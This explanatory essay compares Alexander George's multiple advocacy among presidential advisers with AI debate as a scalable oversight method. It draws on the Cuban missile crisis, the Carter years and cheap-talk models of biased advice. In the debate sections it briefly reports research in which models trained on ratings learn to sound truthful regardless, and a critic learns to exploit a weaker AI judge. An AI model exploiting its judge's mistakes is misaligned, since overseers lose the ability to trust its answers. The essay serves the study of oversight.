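# Competing advisers and the non-expert overseer: multiple advocacy and AI debate

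## What is the overseer's problem?

An overseer is a person or AI model that must decide a question while knowing less about it than its advisers do. The advisers, who may also be people or AI models, supply information, analysis and recommendations, most of which the overseer cannot check. Political scientists have studied this problem in presidents and their officials for decades. AI researchers took it up more recently, because people now rely on models that have read more than they have and often reason better. Both fields have studied the same remedy: letting advisers argue against one another in front of the overseer.

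President John F. Kennedy was in this position on 20 October 1962, when he met the National Security Council to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show him reading two papers, one for a naval blockade and one for an air strike. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a chance to destroy all the missiles. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said a strike would destroy two-thirds at best. By the next day, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor was saying that a strike could destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles. These were probably no more than 60 per cent of the missiles on the island, so a strike would probably have destroyed at most 54 per cent of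 the total. An overseer has to notice that such figures have different bases before he can compare them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied an AI version of this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects debated. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or only explored the technology. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The person then had to pick a side.

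### Debate and consultancy

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot check unaided. In an example from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a model writes a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, and a reader who does not understand the science cannot tell the model how to improve it. This is a practical problem because developers train models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

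In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge (the overseer in a debate experiment) decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the original rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Any increase in one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

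Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because the judge's opinion has changed with every statement, the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to a better answer. If she changes hers to Hawaii she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The exchange leaves out nearly everything one could say about these places. Irving and colleagues count on strong debaters to find the line of argument that matters, and on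 the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In that proposal, debate is a training method. The debaters learn by competing for the judge's verdict, and after training the system can answer without a debate. Many later experiments have skipped the training and had existing models or people debate.

To find out whether an opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline and gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of what training on human ratings might produce. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They also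 tried "open" consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, to see whether a model can persuade a weaker judge even when that answer is wrong. A president who hears from only one department is in a consultancy, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in one too.

### Missing evidence and weaker reasoning

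A judge can know less than the advisers in two ways. One is an information gap, where the advisers have seen evidence that the judge has not. Michael and colleagues created such a gap using science fiction. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a story about 28,000 characters long. The judge never saw the story and had to answer a question about it using the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The average debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the story. Kennedy also faced an information gap. A CIA official showed him enlargements of selected photographs, and according to the agency, its U-2 spy planes had flown no missions over Cuba between 29 August and 14 October.

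A capability gap exists when the advisers reason better than the judge about evidence that all of them can see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give an example from competitive programming in which the task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of *n* linked points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A stronger model wrote a program that rejected a total as impossible only if it was smaller than *n*. The weaker judge model, working alone, traced the program on the sample inputs, found the outputs correct and accepted it.

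The judge did better when a critic joined the exchange. The critic argued that no tree of this kind can have a total below 2*n* − 1, because the top point heads a subtree of size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 points adds at least 1. For three points, the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, but the program accepted it. The judge, which had had the task and the code from the start, worked through this case itself and correctly rejected the program.

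Results differ between the two gaps. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had an article the judges could not see, but found little or no reliable advantage when everyone had the same material. Work from 2026 suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the judge. Carro and colleagues found that, when no text was hidden, people were more accurate after a debate than before it, while weaker AI models mostly were not. Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges gained from a critic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims. A president usually faces both gaps at once and may not know which one is causing the problem. When Taylor and McNamara disagreed about the missiles, one of them might have seen a better figure or done a better calculation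 from the same one.

### From the White House to the debate experiment

In theory, White House policy debates closely match the AI debate experiments. The president corresponds to the judge, and the officials who argue for a position correspond to the debaters. Both settings have rules of argument, but the experiments' rules are strict (word limits, a set number of turns, verified quotations), while the White House's depend on the president's habits. The political scientist Alexander George wanted to make the White House rules firmer through multiple advocacy, a system in which an executive manages a balanced debate among advisers who hold different views.

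Someone also has to set the question and the options. In most debate experiments the researchers do this, and they supply exactly two answers, one of them right, so the judge cannot choose a middle course. In 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers shared the job. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* records Kennedy listing the points to decide, including whether to attack only the missile bases or a broader set of targets, and whether to blockade Cuba instead. His advisers then drafted papers on the options, which he was free to combine. His brother Robert, the Attorney General, suggested a blockade first and bombing if the Soviets kept building, and Kennedy chose the blockade while ordering preparations for a strike.

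In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes a design in which the judge can decline to give a confident verdict if neither side makes a compelling case. Kennedy could also postpone his decision, but according to the JFK Library minutes, sixteen missiles were already in working order and about fifty were expected to be by mid-December, so more missiles would probably become operational while he waited.

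In some AI methods also called debate, several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish these methods from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because a vote produces an answer without an overseer. The government equivalent is a committee that settles its disagreements in private and submits one recommendation. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, opposed this approach. In *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, McCone, the CIA's director, records Bundy saying the day before the council met that it would not serve the president well to offer him only one course of action.

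### Where the match fails

No study appears to have tested the comparison directly, for example by giving the same decision to a group of officials and to a pair of models. The comparison is an analogy between two bodies of evidence, so a finding from one is at most a hypothesis about the other. Michael and colleagues draw a different parallel, with the courtroom, where critics have long complained that the outcome depends on which side has the more skilful lawyer or the larger budget.

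The most serious difference is that most debate experiments have an answer key. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on whether they picked the answer the question's writer had marked correct, even when the question was badly worded. They admit that debates over such questions became arguments about what the writer had in mind. Theorists also assume that a correct answer exists, but more abstractly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as assuming that people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI.

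It is hard to say what that function would return for 20 October 1962. The disputed question of how many missiles a strike would destroy had a true answer, at least in principle. Kennedy's view that the Soviets might respond to a strike by blockading Berlin was a forecast, and since the strike never took place, nobody will find out whether he was right. Robert Kennedy's objection that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor was about values, and even the best-informed people in the room could go on disagreeing about it. AI researchers are aware of the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks of interest are subjective or fuzzy, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* adds that debaters must understand what a person values before they can know which arguments are relevant.

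Officials also have careers and loyalties to consider besides winning the argument, and some of them will carry out whatever the president decides. According to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Joint Chiefs agreed among themselves that they would rather do nothing than limit a strike to the medium-range missiles. On 20 October Kennedy directed that the strike plans include only missiles and missile sites. A day later General Walter Sweeney, who presented the attack plan, strongly recommended hitting the fighters and bombers too, and Kennedy agreed that a strike should probably include them. Sweeney may well have been right. But a president who overrules his generals still needs them to run the operation, which gives them a kind of leverage that debaters in an experiment don't have over a judge.

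The two sides in an AI debate are often copies of one model, as they were for Carro and colleagues and in the matches that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used to measure judges' accuracy. This removes the courtroom problem of one side having the better lawyer. But copies probably share more blind spots than advisers with different careers, such as McNamara and Taylor, and an error that both sides make will not come up in the argument.

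Developers may also train debaters on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment where one model solved mathematics problems, a critic challenged it, and a weaker AI judge ruled between them. Training with the critic led to less exploitation of the judge's mistakes than training without one, but the critic was liable to learn to exploit the judge instead unless the researchers constrained the players. Officials also learn what a president likes to hear, but they cannot practise on him repeatedly before a meeting.

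### Good decisions and good outcomes

A president's decision should be judged by how well it used what the president knew, or could have found out, at the time. Without a correct answer to compare it with, people tend to judge it by its outcome instead, but a good outcome may owe a great deal to luck. At the meeting of 20 October, McCone acknowledged that the government did not know for certain whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Anyone assessing Kennedy's choice has to ask how well he and his advisers handled that uncertainty, which the peaceful end of the crisis does not show.

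In AI experiments too, a correct final answer doesn't always show that the task was done properly, even when there is an answer key. Elasky and colleagues describe a trial debate on a mathematics problem in which the first model's final number was correct, but its solution rested on a claim about which sequence was best, and the critic accepted that claim without testing it. Scoring only the final number would have counted the debate as a success. In another trial, the critic said the derivation was sound and the arithmetic verified, but the answer was wrong. For that reason, the researchers excluded this type of mathematics problem from their main experiments and used programming and logic puzzles, where passing the test is closer to having done the task.

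## What is multiple advocacy?

Government departments disagree about foreign policy because they have different information and different goals. Executives often try to suppress these disagreements, but Alexander George thought a president could use them to make better decisions. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that the executive turn conflicts inside the government into "a balanced system of policy analysis and debate".

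Under this system the executive has three duties. He must see that someone argues for each option worth considering. He must even out the resources advisers need to argue well, or compensate those who have fewer. He must also spot faults in the process, which George called malfunctions, and correct them before they harm his decision. The advocates normally come from different parts of the government, but the executive can bring in outsiders when nobody inside will argue for an option.

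The executive listens to the debate and then decides alone. This matters because severe conflict can keep a group from reaching a decision, as Joseph Bower recognised. In an experiment that George discussed, Bower had 58 committees of three Harvard business students plan investments, deciding either unanimously or by majority. George suggested that a group with a leader might keep the benefits of conflict and avoid much of the deadlock. Bower had not tested that arrangement, so George's suggestion was a guess, though a reasonable one.

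### What the advisers and the executive need

An adviser can be right and still lose the argument, so George wanted no great inequality among advisers in competence on the subject, information, analytical staff, standing with the president or skill at persuading and bargaining. He also had less obvious advantages in mind. An official has more influence over a decision if his department will carry it out, or if he has allies in Congress or the press. George cites the defence analyst Henry Rowen, who observed that a department's bargaining power need not match its knowledge. A president who is not an expert will find it hard to correct for these inequalities. When an argument sounds weak, he may not be able to tell whether it is weak or whether the adviser had no staff to develop it.

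Evening out advisers' resources starts with choosing whom to invite. George advised that planning groups should include people with enough influence, competence and bargaining skill, not just one representative from each agency. A department that sends a junior official is represented but probably has no effective advocate. A president cannot set two copies of one adviser against each other, as AI researchers can, so he has to strengthen the weaker side by lending it analysts or giving it more of his time.

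George also required the executive to take part, because someone with authority has to monitor and regulate the debate. Presidents find this hard to keep up. In May 1961, a month after the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, McGeorge Bundy wrote to Kennedy that the president had overstrained his calendar, limited his chances for thought and used his staff incompletely (Burke 2024, *The National Security Advisor and Staff*). Bundy asked for a regular time each day to discuss national security.

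George saw the value of naive questions. Experts often tacitly agree not to challenge one another's expertise, and a generalist, who has made no such agreement, can ask questions that would never occur to them. But George doubted that a president, as leader of the group, could play this part adequately himself. If he was right, the overseer needs someone else in the room who is willing to look ignorant by asking such questions.

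The remaining condition is enough time for a proper exchange of arguments. Roger Hilsman, an official in Kennedy's State Department, had earlier written that a policy debate of this kind works only when circumstances "make no demand for speed". George accepted that crises strain multiple advocacy, but he thought they also make it more important, since people under pressure tend to consider fewer options. Later experiments support his claim about pressure. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describe one by Mann and Tan, who gave two groups the same amount of time for a task but hinted to one of them that it would have to hurry. That group thought of fewer alternatives and gave less thought to consequences. But Renshon and Renshon also point out that a small circle with centralised authority can respond faster to a crisis, which may be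 a good reason for a president to exclude some advisers.

### Nine malfunctions

George identified nine malfunctions by studying cases in which American presidents had to decide whether to commit the country, intervene or escalate. The examples here come from the same cases.

1. The president and his advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is and what to do about it. In 1965 President Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic after little deliberation, on the questionable assumption that a coup in the style of Fidel Castro was coming.
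2. The advisers disagree, but their debate leaves out important options. James Thomson, a former White House official, asserted that Johnson asked for all the options on Vietnam and that his advisers converged on bombing the North anyway.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman and his advisers defined the situation in a way that left resistance as the only course.
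4. The advisers settle their differences without the president's knowledge and bring him a unanimous recommendation. In 1964 officials pressed Johnson to back the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, and he might have heard little of the case against it if Bundy had not stepped in.
5. The advisers agree in private that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him. In November 1950, by the political scientist Richard Neustadt's account, Truman's advisers feared that General Douglas MacArthur's advance in Korea risked a larger war with China, and none of them asked Truman to change the general's orders.
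6. The president depends on a single channel of information. In the Dominican crisis, Washington sent an envoy to get a second view only after it had decided to intervene.
7. Only the people promoting a plan have checked its main assumptions. The CIA planned the Bay of Pigs landing and was also the main judge of its chances.
8. The president hears an objection to a course he favours but does not have qualified people examine it. In 1961 several officials warned Kennedy against a deeper commitment in Vietnam, and he ordered no careful study of their doubts.
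9. The president is impressed by a consensus and does not ask how firm it is or how his advisers reached it. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger had serious doubts but said little in the meetings.

Historians and participants have disputed some of these episodes. Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State, and General Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, both later qualified Neustadt's story about November 1950. George's own explanation was that Washington's anxiety peaked around 9 November, then faded over the quiet days after the Chinese forces broke off contact. By 21 November Acheson believed that MacArthur should have a chance to try his offensive before anyone changed his orders. On this reading, the malfunction is clear only early in the month, when the advisers were worried but kept quiet. Later they said nothing because they were no longer worried.

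George admitted that decisions about intervention and escalation were a narrow base for a general theory, and he wanted a broader one. He identified the malfunctions by comparing what happened with a model of rational decision-making. A president can therefore learn from the list what can go wrong with advice, but not how often each malfunction occurs or whether correcting it would have changed the decision.

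Several of the nine are forms of premature agreement, and a determined opponent would help with those. Others can persist even when officials argue fiercely. For example, officials can argue over how heavily to bomb when nobody has proposed not bombing. Officials who want a particular option can also present it alongside "straw man" alternatives that no president would choose, so that he seems to have a choice.

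Advisers can also argue vigorously while being ill-informed. In 1954 President Eisenhower considered American air strikes to relieve the French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. George judged the debate among Eisenhower's advisers unusually vigorous and effective, but concluded that none of them had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. General Matthew Ridgway, who opposed intervention, prepared a detailed study, but he seems to have submitted it formally in late April, after Eisenhower had decided against intervening. The debate could only give Eisenhower information that his advisers already had.

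### The custodian

George wanted one official, whom he called the custodian, to be clearly responsible for keeping the advisory process fair and complete without arguing for a policy. He gave the job to the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now called the national security adviser. His 1980 book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*, sets out six tasks, which Burke reproduces. The custodian balances resources among the advisers, strengthens the weaker advocates, and brings in new ones to argue for unpopular options. The custodian also sets up extra channels of information, arranges independent evaluation of options and their premises when necessary, and watches for malfunctions in the process and corrects them.

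Robert Cutler came closest to being a model. He was a Boston banker whom Eisenhower put in charge of the National Security Council's work in 1953. Most of Eisenhower's special assistants were not experts in foreign affairs or defence. They ran the system for him and were generally not independent sources of advice. Even so, Burke finds that no national security adviser, including those who served Eisenhower, has taken on all six tasks.

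George named four jobs that the custodian should not also hold: policy adviser to the president, public spokesman for existing policies, "watch-dog" of the president's personal power, and implementer of decisions already made. He expected each to create serious role conflicts.

The conflict is clearest for a policy adviser, because anyone who wants a particular outcome has a motive to tilt the process towards it. Burke reports that the secret recordings of the missile crisis show Bundy mostly voicing his own views, when he could have been testing assumptions or drawing out neglected opinions. Under Johnson he often urged the president to explore the options on Vietnam more deeply, but his memos sometimes favoured the courses he preferred. Some accounts of the Multilateral Force affair say he was protecting Johnson's freedom to choose, while George notes others that say he secretly opposed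 the force and had been waiting for his chance. A president can't easily tell whether a custodian is protecting the choice or steering it, and neither can the officials who have to trust the custodian with their arguments.

A public spokesman has to defend the current policy, so it is awkward for him to invite attacks on it. Bundy became one of the chief defenders of the war in Vietnam. He debated the scholar Hans Morgenthau without Johnson's permission, and Johnson was so angry that he told an aide he would fire Bundy. A custodian should find advocates for unpopular options, but a watchdog of the president's power has to ask how much each option would hurt the president politically, and unpopular ones are likely to hurt him more.

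An adviser who also runs an operation has a stake in reports that it is going well. The worst example is the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, long after George wrote, in which the staff of the National Security Council took direct control of secret arms dealings with Iran. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, found that nobody had ever periodically evaluated the initiative's progress. Burke considers running operations the riskiest addition to the adviser's role.

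Later holders of the post have mostly accepted a looser standard, that of the "honest broker". Brent Scowcroft, who served Presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush, told Burke that the adviser first had to convince the other officials that the president would hear their views honestly. Once they believed that, he said, they would expect the adviser to have views too, provided he presented them without putting theirs at a disadvantage. Scowcroft thus allowed the adviser to give policy advice, which George had ruled out.

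### Other ways to organise advice

George placed multiple advocacy between two existing kinds of system. One was centralised analysis, which President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had recently strengthened. Kissinger's staff commissioned studies from the departments and reviewed the alternatives for the president. George illustrates the advantages of this system with Nixon's decision on biological weapons. They had little support outside the Army, and most of their supporters there belonged to a single specialist branch. The question had never reached the president because neither the Secretary of State nor the Secretary of Defense would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. A study ordered by the White House brought it to Nixon, who renounced the weapons.

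A central staff's judgement can replace debate among officials. If the staff has missed something, the officials who could have pointed it out may not be in the discussion. George did not want to abolish such staffs, and he thought good analysts who reported directly to the executive could restrain the one-sided analysis that advocates produce. Under multiple advocacy, though, the analysts' work goes into the debate along with everyone else's.

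The opposite system was unregulated bargaining. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that agencies pursuing their own aims could reach sensible policies by adjusting to one another, sometimes without communicating or even knowing who the others were. Nobody needs to manage this process, so nobody makes up for differences in power, and a strong agency with a bad idea can beat a weak one with a good idea. Lindblom conceded that bargaining in the wrong place at the wrong time explained "some of the worst aspects of American government".

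A courtroom-style hearing has more structure. In 1970 a State Department task force said that the department's lack of a system for challenging policy with an opposing view was a major weakness. Acheson praised Truman for running the National Security Council somewhat like a law court. George was sceptical of this praise because Truman relied on Acheson's special competence, so the formal procedure worked in Acheson's favour. Acheson disliked Kennedy's more informal meetings in 1962, where he had less influence, which suggests that advisers may not be reliable judges of which system is fair.

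In a court or an AI debate, the sides are fixed in advance. Multiple advocacy has no set number of sides, and the executive, unlike a judge, must look for arguments that nobody has made.

The easiest remedy to arrange is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured view whatever he or she believes. George was doubtful, and cited Thomson's account of how the Johnson administration had "domesticated" its doubters on Vietnam, including George Ball of the State Department, by treating their objections as a role they played. Multiple advocacy depends on authentic dissenters, who argue against a view because they reject it. They are likely to know the case better and to keep pressing it, and they usually have a department's support, but they are harder to find at short notice.

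### Destler's objection

I. M. Destler, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, replied to George in the same issue of the journal. In *Comment*, Destler (1972) complained that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but said very little about how its holder would get the leverage to perform it. He saw the same flaw in older plans to reorganise the government. A custodian has to tell a Secretary of Defense that his plan needs an independent check, or find time with the president for someone the secretary would like to keep out. The custodian has only a small staff to set against the secretary's department and, perhaps, friends in Congress. Destler was not reassured by the example of Cutler, who seemed to him to have had far less influence than the role would require.

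Destler thinks an official like this has to draw much of his leverage from the president's confidence. George's list of forbidden jobs makes that difficult, because an official usually wins a president's confidence by giving good advice, protecting his interests and getting things done. A custodian who does none of these may be fair but have no power. Destler quotes Kissinger as saying that he had to spend considerable time making sure people carried out presidential orders in the spirit the president intended. If departments can quietly ignore a decision, someone close to the president has to follow it up, and the obvious person is the custodian, whom George wanted to keep out of operations.

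Destler also pointed out that open debate can make it harder for a president to overrule his advisers. He quoted Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, who had observed that a president choosing between conflicting pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers, and rebuffs some of them. A president will therefore be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on a position. Debate before the president encourages officials to do this, because they commit themselves in front of their colleagues.

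George wrote a rejoinder to Destler in the same issue and kept the custodian in his 1980 book. The six tasks he set out there are demanding and include strengthening some advocates against others, which makes Destler's question more pressing. A later case suggests that the custodian's authority can come from closeness to the president, which suits Destler's view better than George's, though one case cannot settle the matter. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy Review* (2014) examines how Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, managed a review of the war in Iraq. Hadley improved the decision process by acting as an honest broker, and he also promoted alternative policy ideas. He could do both mainly because other officials saw him as a credible agent of the president.

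### Four decisions under Carter

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Alexander Moens (1988) tested the system on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, which came close to George's design. He studied four decisions: the proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals in the SALT II arms talks with the Soviet Union, the response to the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of normal diplomatic relations with China, and the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was the custodian. Moens found George's basic principles sound but challenged several of the rules.

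Moens's most damaging finding was that the system did not produce multiple options when the advisers' opinions did not differ widely. George had assumed that a large government contains enough disagreement for the executive to harness. If the advisers already think alike, careful chairing and equal speaking time will give the president several versions of one view. Moens concluded that a president has to insist on a reasonable range of opinions when he appoints his advisers. AI debate avoids this problem by assigning opposite answers, but then one debater may be defending an answer it would not have chosen.

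In such cases, Moens found, the custodian could improve the process by joining the argument, which contradicts George. When every other adviser favours the same course, a custodian who speaks up can give the president a second option. George's own remedy was to bring in an outside advocate, but a custodian who already knows the issue and has access to the president can act sooner. Moens added that the custodian should not routinely give advice. He also thought George was too strict in keeping the custodian away from diplomacy and public speaking.

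The same presidency shows how this can go wrong. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, describes how Brzezinski changed from a broker into an advocate over the four decisions. According to the official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*, the adviser's role as a public advocate worsened already difficult relations with the State Department and others. That fits George's original warning about spokesmen better than it fits Moens's more relaxed view. Moens blamed the breakdown more narrowly on the custodian's disregard for the free flow of information and for open participation among the advisers. In his account, Brzezinski caused harm by keeping other people's arguments from being heard properly, not merely by having opinions.

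The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance, because a custodian who adds an option to a thin debate may look much the same to the president at the time as one who crowds out the others. As a safeguard, Moens proposed that the president insist on being told of every policy debate among his advisers and on a fair hearing for every option. This gives the work of supervision back to the president, who created the custodian partly because he did not have time for it. The evidence also comes from only four decisions, under one president with one strong-minded adviser, so it shows that a custodian's advocacy can help, but not how often.

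### The costs of conflict

George and Stern (2002) revisited the 1972 proposal in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, describing presidents as steering between the dangers of excessive conformity and destructive conflict among advocates. The original design dealt mainly with conformity. But advisers who compete for a president's favour may also hoard information, leak to the press or attack one another's motives, so a president who encourages them to disagree has to keep the disagreement from going that far.

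George and Stern reviewed three decades of research and concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors. They thought devil's advocates gave some help against conformity, despite serious difficulties in using them. They also acknowledged that governments had applied multiple advocacy unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate. Presidents have adopted parts of it, for some decisions, with custodians who also had other jobs. When such a process goes badly, supporters can blame the president's departures from the system, although critics can respond that every president will depart from it.

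Other researchers have been more concerned about too much disagreement. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* (2016) uses the term "polythink" for a state in which group members hold so many opinions, and push them so hard, that the group becomes disjointed or cannot act. Kowert, in *Groupthink or Deadlock*, compares Eisenhower with Ronald Reagan and argues that efforts to avoid conformity can end in deadlock, which he considers the more serious problem. Both presidents could learn from their advisers and change their policies, but each did so in his own way. How much advice a leader can use depends on his leadership style.

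George's system protects against deadlock by letting the president decide while his advisers are still arguing, but this works only if he is willing to do so. A president who dislikes confrontation may put off the decision or pick a compromise that nobody has defended, and more advocates will then make his position harder. Mitchell, in *Building Effective Advisory System*, objects that anyone who prescribes multiple advocacy has to expect presidents to adapt to a system that may not fit how they think. In the cases he examined, presidents rarely changed their way of taking advice midway.

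## Why can advisers who want to win still inform a judge?

Alexander George expected presidents to learn from officials who each wanted their own policy to win. It is not obvious that they can, because advisers who care about the outcome choose their words for effect, and an overseer who knows this will discount what they say. Economists and computer scientists have modeled the problem mathematically. In most of their models the overseer can learn from such advisers, but only under particular assumptions about what the advisers know, what they can prove and how the overseer reasons. To analyze these models, they look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would do better by changing only their own.

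### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a department knows how much money a programme needs and the minister does not. The need could be anything from zero to £100 million, with every sum equally likely. The minister wants to grant exactly what the programme needs, and the department wants £10 million more. If the minister believed the department's figure, the department would overstate the need by £10 million. If he always took £10 million off, it would overstate the need by £20 million, so he cannot rely on any exact figure it gives him.

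The minister can still learn something from a biased department. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that in equilibrium a biased adviser in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. If both sides dislike overshooting and undershooting equally, the department can credibly say "under 30" or "over 30" but nothing more precise. The minister then grants the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the true need is 30, the department would like 40, which is equally far from both grants. It prefers 15 when the need is 29 and 65 when the need is 31, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

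The ranges become finer as the bias shrinks. A department that wanted only £1 million extra could distinguish seven ranges, while one that wanted £25 million extra could tell the minister nothing he would believe. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under some further assumptions, the overseer does better as the adviser's preferences move closer to his own, provided both settle on the most informative equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

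In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study an overseer who hears two experts in turn. When both are biased in the same direction, the overseer never gains by consulting both. If two spending departments both ask for too much, the minister does just as well by hearing only the less biased one. When the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A treasury that wants to spend less will dispute an inflated figure, so the department has less to gain from inflating it. If each expert speaks only once, the overseer still cannot learn the whole truth in equilibrium, but a longer debate can reveal it if the experts are able to rebut one another.

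The result depends on the strong assumptions that both experts know the truth exactly, that they disagree about a single number, and that the overseer knows the direction and size of each one's bias. The last assumption can fail when, for example, a president knows that a general favors air strikes but not how strongly. Even under these assumptions, Krishna and Morgan showed that opposed experts can reveal everything but may not, because models of this kind always have an equilibrium in which the overseer ignores the advisers and they have no reason to say anything useful.

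### What a biased adviser's surprise is worth

An adviser's bias can itself make his advice useful. The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) showed this for a rational decision maker who receives imperfect advice. Suppose an overseer must accept or reject an option X, which he thinks is good with probability 0.7. Without advice he accepts it and is right 70 per cent of the time.

One adviser favours X and endorses it 95 per cent of the time if it is good and 60 per cent if it is bad. His endorsement raises the probability that X is good only from 0.7 to 0.79, so the overseer accepts X, as he would have done without advice. In 15.5 cases out of 100, the adviser says no. X is good in 3.5 of these and bad in 12, so the probability that it is good drops to 3.5/15.5, or about 0.23, and the overseer should reject it. An overseer who follows this adviser is right 78.5 per cent of the time.

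Another adviser dislikes X. He endorses it 40 per cent of the time if it is good and 5 per cent of the time if it is bad. His "no" lowers the probability that X is good to 0.60, which is still high enough for the overseer to accept it. His rare "yes" raises the probability to 0.95, but the overseer was already going to accept. He never affects the choice, even though he is exactly as good as the first adviser at telling good options from bad and has the opposite bias.

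A neutral adviser may not help either. Averaged over good and bad options, the adviser who favours X is right 67.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a neutral adviser has that same accuracy whether X is good or bad. A "no" from him lowers the probability that X is good only to 0.53, so the overseer accepts X whatever the adviser says and gains nothing from the advice.

Calvert concluded that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek advice that leans towards what he already believes, even when it is no easier to get than other advice. To an outsider, this looks like closed-mindedness. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. She argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

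The stakes also determine which bias is useful. If X is an air strike, and a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a missed opportunity, the overseer should strike only when the probability that it is good exceeds 0.8. At 0.7, he will hold back. The hawkish adviser's endorsement raises the probability to 0.79, now just below the threshold, while an endorsement from the adviser who dislikes strikes raises it to 0.95, which is enough to justify the strike.

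With the original stakes, and if the two advisers make their errors independently, hearing both gives these results:

| Adviser who favours X | Adviser who dislikes X | How often | Probability that X is good | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 27.5% | 0.97 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 57.0% | 0.70 | Accept |
| No | Yes | 2.0% | 0.70 | Accept |
| No | No | 13.5% | 0.16 | Reject |

With the second adviser, the overseer is right 79.3 per cent of the time, only 0.8 of a percentage point more than with one. The whole gain comes from the 2 per cent of cases in which both advisers recommend against their own inclinations. In the 59 per cent of cases where they disagree, their advice cancels out and leaves the overseer at 0.70, where he began.

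These gains depend on the overseer knowing how each adviser is biased. If he mistook the adviser who favours X for a neutral one, he would put the probability after a "no" at 0.53 and accept X anyway, losing the whole benefit. The example also fixes how often each adviser says "yes", but a real adviser who realised that only his "no" could change the decision might stop saying it. If both advisers relied on the same faulty report, their errors would not be independent, so their agreement would deserve less weight than it has in the table.

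### Evidence that advisers can hide but not fake

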